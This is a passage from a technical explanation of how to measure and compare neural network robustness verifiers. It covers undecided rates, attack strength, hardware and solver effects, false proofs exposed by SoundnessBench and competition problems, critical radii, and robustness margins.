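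Sometimes two methods have never been run on the same images. Liao and colleagues could not run GCP-CROWN, and its published results on CNN-B-Adv used a slightly easier set of images, with a robustness upper bound of 65% instead of 62%. They therefore compared each method with a shared baseline. GCP-CROWN verified 2 percentage points more than β-CROWN on the easier set, and Hybrid MILP verified 9 points more than α,β-CROWN on the other. This removes most of the effect of the easier images, but the baseline's time limit was 90 seconds in the GCP-CROWN comparison and 2,000 seconds in the Hybrid MILP comparison.

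Testing more images reduces the sampling error but not the share of undecided images. Ladner and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 6.58% of images for a seven-layer network called CNN-7 and 14.33% for a wider version, a difference far too large to be due to chance. If every time-out is an undecided image, the true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for CNN-7 and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider network. The verifier clearly decides fewer images for the wider network, but either network could be the more robust because the ranges overlap.

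### The same adversarial examples

A stronger attack lowers the undecided rate without any new proofs, because it moves images from undecided to falsified. Tjeng and colleagues report that on SDP-MLP-A, PGD found an adversarial error of 11.51% and their solver found 14.36%, which is still only a lower bound on the true error. The table combines the solver's proofs first with PGD's adversarial examples alone, then with the solver's own.

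| Network | ε | Undecided, PGD's examples | Undecided, solver's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-MLP-A | 0.1 | 19.30% | 16.45% |
| Adv-CNN-A | 0.1 | 3.11% | 3.00% |
| Adv-MLP-B | 0.1 | 0.71% | 0% |
| LP-CNN-B | 0.3 | 4.49% | 0.07% |
| LP-CNN-A | 0.4 | 9.76% | 0% |

The proofs are identical in both columns. On LP-CNN-A, a study that relied on PGD to find adversarial examples would have reported almost a tenth of the images as undecided, even though all of them could be decided.

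Even the same attack can give different rates on different runs, because PGD starts from random points. *SoundnessBench* reports runs of α,β-CROWN with five random seeds on a small network with planted adversarial examples. Depending on the seed, α,β-CROWN falsified from 55.6% to 66.7% of the images, apparently five or six out of nine.

A proof search can also find adversarial examples, and how many it finds depends on how it splits the problem. On two small networks with sigmoid activations, α,β-CROWN falsified none of the 11 planted cases when it split on units, and 4 when it split the range of input values instead. The average rate for input splitting is 65%, but that average gives equal weight to a network with one planted case and a network with ten.

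When whole tools are compared, one with a weaker prover can solve more instances because its attack is better. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, the deliberately minimal SuperSimple solved 1,551 instances and nnenum solved 1,378. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while nnenum found 695 counterexamples and 683 proofs. Part of the gap is because SuperSimple ran on 17 benchmarks and nnenum on 13.

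The simplest remedy is to pool the adversarial examples from every tool and use the same set of falsified images for each tool. Liao and colleagues did this with the examples from α,β-CROWN. The difference between two undecided rates then equals the difference in the share of images verified, however strong the attack is. If two papers used different attacks on the same images, a reader can still compare their verified accuracies, as long as the proofs are sound.

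### Equal seconds, unequal work

A time-out in seconds allows more computation on a faster machine. Tjeng and colleagues ran their MILP solver on 8 virtual processors at 2.2 GHz with 8 GB of memory. Liao and colleagues had 32 cores at 4 GHz, 256 GB of memory and two high-end graphics cards. A MILP solver gets much further in 1,200 seconds on the second machine than on the first, though a table would list the same time-out for both.

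No single factor converts running times on a graphics card to running times on an ordinary processor, because the ratio depends on the method, as with the two stages of Hybrid MILP. The competition instead equalises cost and lets entrants choose different hardware. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN ran with a graphics card and PyRAT ran without one. The large gaps between them on the image benchmarks therefore reflect the choice of machine as well as the method. In 2026 PyRAT ran with a card too, so a change in its results between the two years could come from the hardware, the software or both.

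The solver underneath a verifier matters as well. Tjeng and colleagues repeated one experiment with two free MILP solvers in place of the commercial solver Gurobi, using the same network, LP-CNN-A at ε = 0.1. The undecided rates follow from their bounds on the adversarial error:

| Solver | Adversarial error | Undecided | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 4.38% | 0% | 3.5 s |
| Cbc | 4.30–4.82% | 0.52% | 18.9 s |
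| GLPK | 3.50–7.30% | 3.80% | 35.8 s |

Seemingly minor settings can have an effect of the same size. With Gurobi, replacing each unit's separate lower and upper bounds with a single symmetric bound raised the time-out rate from 0% to 3%.

Researchers should therefore state the processor, graphics card, memory, number of threads, and solver, including its version. For a verifier that uses a graphics card, the batch size (the number of cases it processes at once) and the numerical precision also matter. Researchers should also say whether the limit includes start-up time and the attack, and whether the machine was working on several images at once. Without these details, a 100-second time-out in one paper can't be compared with a 100-second time-out in another.

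### False proofs

An unsound verifier can lower its undecided rate by marking claims as proved when they are false or when its method can't support them. Rounding is one source of such errors. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits. If a computer adds 1 to 100,000,000 in this format and then subtracts 100,000,000, the answer is 0, because the first sum is rounded back to 100,000,000. A verifier adds long chains of such numbers. If the exact lower bound on the correct class's lead is −0.000001 and rounding turns it into +0.000001, the verifier reports the image as proved robust, although the exact bound doesn't prove it.

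A verifier can avoid this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This makes the bounds slightly looser, so a verifier that rounds this way may leave a few more images undecided than one that doesn't. PyRAT's bounds stay sound under floating-point arithmetic, according to a description reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues.

Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that broke the constraints by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this enlarges the allowed region, so one tool could correctly prove the original problem while another correctly falsified the enlarged one. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organisers recompute the network's output with fixed software versions. They acknowledge that a case very close to the boundary can still give a different result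 on another system.

Programming errors can distort results far more than rounding can. On most benchmarks, they are discovered only when another tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported 100% of a vision transformer benchmark as verified, and no entrant found a counterexample. The organisers later traced the result to a fault in how Marabou used an external solver.

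The planted counterexamples in *SoundnessBench* can expose such errors without a second tool. Each one lies near a corner of its ε-ball, with every input changed by at least 98% of ε. The researchers trained the network to misclassify that point and to resist attacks everywhere else. After they removed the instances where strong attacks could find a counterexample, 206 with hidden counterexamples remained. They mixed these with 260 ordinary instances so that developers can't assume every instance has a counterexample.

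With 100 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs, while PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none. The last two columns show the share of ordinary instances that each verifier reported as verified.

| Network type | Faulty verifier | False proofs | Ordinary instances "verified" | Same, verifiers without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average pooling | α,β-CROWN | 10 of 20 | 75% | 0% |
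| tanh activations | Marabou 2023 | 10 of 18 | 50% | 0% |
| vision transformer | Marabou 2023 | 19 of 20 | 100% | 0% |

On the ordinary transformer instances, Marabou's undecided rate was 0% and α,β-CROWN's was 100%, but choosing Marabou based on those rates alone would have been a mistake.

The fault in α,β-CROWN came from the library auto_LiRPA, which NeuralSAT also uses. An average-pooling layer replaces each small patch of values with its mean. The code assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap, but in these networks they do. The developers have fixed the fault. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, although its developers suspect the link to Gurobi.

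Passing this test is weak evidence of soundness. To measure its sensitivity, the researchers put faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One fault shrank the ε-ball and all intermediate bounds towards their values at the original image. On four networks, the first false proof appeared only when the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%. Another fault dropped a random share of the cases in each round of branch and bound, and it went undetected until that share reached 38% to 45%. The benchmark misses smaller faults even though shrinking the ball by just over 2% already excludes the planted point. This is probably because these networks are hard to verify, and a slightly faulty verifier times out before it completes a false proof.

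The competition also includes 100 problems with known answers. Edoardo Manino built them by encoding logical formulas as ReLU networks. Half of the formulas can be satisfied and half can't, so the problems can expose both false counterexamples and false proofs.

Across the regular track in 2026, Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and 1 for α,β-CROWN, including cases where a tool failed to supply its counterexample. An undecided rate is easier to trust when it is reported with the number of contradicted verdicts. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require a proof that a separate program can check.

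### The same perturbation radius

For a given image, let a be the largest radius at which the verifier finishes a proof within the time limit, and b the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds. A proof at one radius also holds at every smaller radius, and an adversarial example found at one radius remains valid at every larger one. The image is therefore verified for ε up to a, falsified from b upwards, and undecided in between.

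Among the correctly classified images, the undecided rate at radius ε is

(share with a < ε) − (share with b ≤ ε).

Both shares start at 0 for tiny ε and reach 1 for large ε, so their difference is 0 at both ends. Five made-up images, with (a, b) equal to (0.01, 0.03), (0.02, 0.05), (0.03, 0.08), (0.04, 0.10) and (0.06, 0.12), give these counts:

| ε | Verified | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
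| 0.005 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.045 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.09 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.13 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The undecided rate is low at small ε, where almost every image is easy to prove robust, and at large ε, where almost every image is easy to attack. It peaks in between, where neither method works well. A rate of 0 can therefore mean that every image is robust or that every image fails. Three of the four versions of Liu and colleagues' largest MNIST network show the rise and the start of the fall, with an estimated rate that rose steeply between ε = 0.1 and 0.2 and was slightly lower at 0.3.

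Comparing undecided rates at different radii is risky, and published tables make it easy to do. Liao and colleagues tested 5×100 at ε = 0.026 but 5×200 at ε = 0.015, so the lower undecided rate on 5×200 doesn't show that the wider network is easier to verify. The same problem affects the two eight-layer networks, which they also tested at different radii.

When each radius has its own network, comparing the undecided rates doesn't show what would happen to either network if only ε changed. In the tests with a limit of 1,000 seconds, the CNN-7 trained for 2/255 had 6.58% time-outs, and the one trained for 8/255 had 1.34%. The 8/255 network classifies 57% of the images correctly, compared with 84% for the 2/255 network, so fewer of its images needed a proof, and more of those that did had an adversarial example.

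### The distance left to a proof

An undecided verdict omits most of what the verifier has computed. When the verifier stops, it usually has a lower bound on the correct class's lead. A proof needs this bound to be positive, so the amount by which it falls short measures how far the verifier was from a proof. In the small network worked by hand, intervals and triangles both left the image undecided at ε = 1, but the interval bound fell short by 1.2 and the triangle bound by only 0.2.

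Liao and colleagues call this quantity the distance to verify, and a negative distance means that the proof succeeded. For one CIFAR-10 image on CNN-B-Adv, they computed it separately for the nine rival classes, keeping 14 ReLUs exact. Eight of the distances were between −1.47 and −5.6, but the ninth was 0.64, so a single rival class kept the image undecided. The figure to report for an image is the largest distance, because the mean, here −3.16, would wrongly suggest that the proof succeeded easily. The positive distance fell to 0.38 with 45 exact ReLUs and to 0.32 with 60. This progress would not change the undecided rate, because the image was still undecided.

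The distance is useful for comparing verifiers on the same network, but not across networks, because multiplying all of a network's class scores by ten makes every distance ten times as large without changing any prediction. Dividing the distance by the correct class's lead on the unchanged image removes this effect. A small distance also doesn't mean that the image is robust. The image may have an adversarial example, in which case a sound verifier can never bring the distance to zero or below. The smallest lead the attack finds is an upper limit on the true minimum lead, and the verifier's bound is a lower limit, so the gap between them shows how much remains unknown.

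### Critical radii and robustness distributions

A second way to keep more information is to let ε vary. The critical radius of an image is the largest ε at which the network is still locally robust on that image. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, argue for measuring it on many images instead of testing them at one fixed ε. Choosing a fixed ε requires knowing in advance which perturbations matter. It also doesn't show how much perturbation the network can tolerate on each image, so two networks with the same robust accuracy at that ε can differ greatly at a slightly larger one. The critical radii of a set of images form the network's robustness distribution.

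A verifier can find a critical radius by binary search, testing a middle value and moving up after a proof or down after a counterexample. Time-outs disrupt this because a query that times out doesn't show whether to move up or down. Bosman and colleagues use a variant called k-binary search, which runs k queries at different radii in parallel. As soon as one query finishes, the search cancels any others that its result makes redundant. For example, a proof at 0.02 also settles 0.01, and a counterexample at 0.06 also settles 0.07.

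Suppose the query at radius 0.02 ends in a proof, the one at 0.04 times out, and the one at 0.06 finds a counterexample. The next round tries 0.03, which gives a proof, and 0.05, which times out. The critical radius is then at least 0.03 and below 0.06. A test at 0.04 alone would have reported only "undecided". Time-outs and memory failures widen the gap between the two bounds, which would otherwise be one grid step.

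Bosman and colleagues use the largest proved radius as their estimate. This is a lower bound on the true value, so their curves underestimate robustness, as verified accuracy does. Plotting the smallest falsified radius as a second curve would show the effect of the time-outs directly. At any ε, the vertical gap between the two curves is the undecided rate among correctly classified images, so one figure would replace a separate table for every radius.

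They measured the distributions for 12 widely used fully connected MNIST networks. For 11 of them, the critical radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. They found no significant difference between training and test images. An image with a large critical radius on one network tended to have a large one on others, although the tendency was weaker for test images and had clear exceptions. This correlation is a good reason to compare networks, as well as verifiers, on the same images.

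The time limit also affects this method. On some networks for CIFAR-10 and the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, complete verification took so much computation that the researchers describe the precision of the distributions as limited. Where most queries time out, the curve of proved radii depends on the verifier as much as on the network. The distributions also weren't log-normal for most of the adversarially trained networks, although adversarial training generally increased the critical radii.

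Whole distributions are hard to rank, so Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, reduce each one to a single number. The user chooses a tolerated share of failures σ, such as 5%, and the robustness margin is the largest ε at which the network is robust on the other 95% of correctly classified images. Only the least robust images determine this value. If the verifier can prove that 95% of the images are robust at some radius, the margin is at least that large, even if most of them would be undecided at twice the radius. The margin can therefore be known accurately even when a network's undecided rate is high at a larger, standard ε.

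The margin is still an estimate from a sample. In tests by Kielhöfer and colleagues, a method that assumes nothing about the distribution needed at least 200 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks. With fewer than 20, it sometimes rated one of two equally robust networks as more robust. A method that assumes a log-normal distribution needed only 100 images, but that assumption is least safe for adversarially trained networks.
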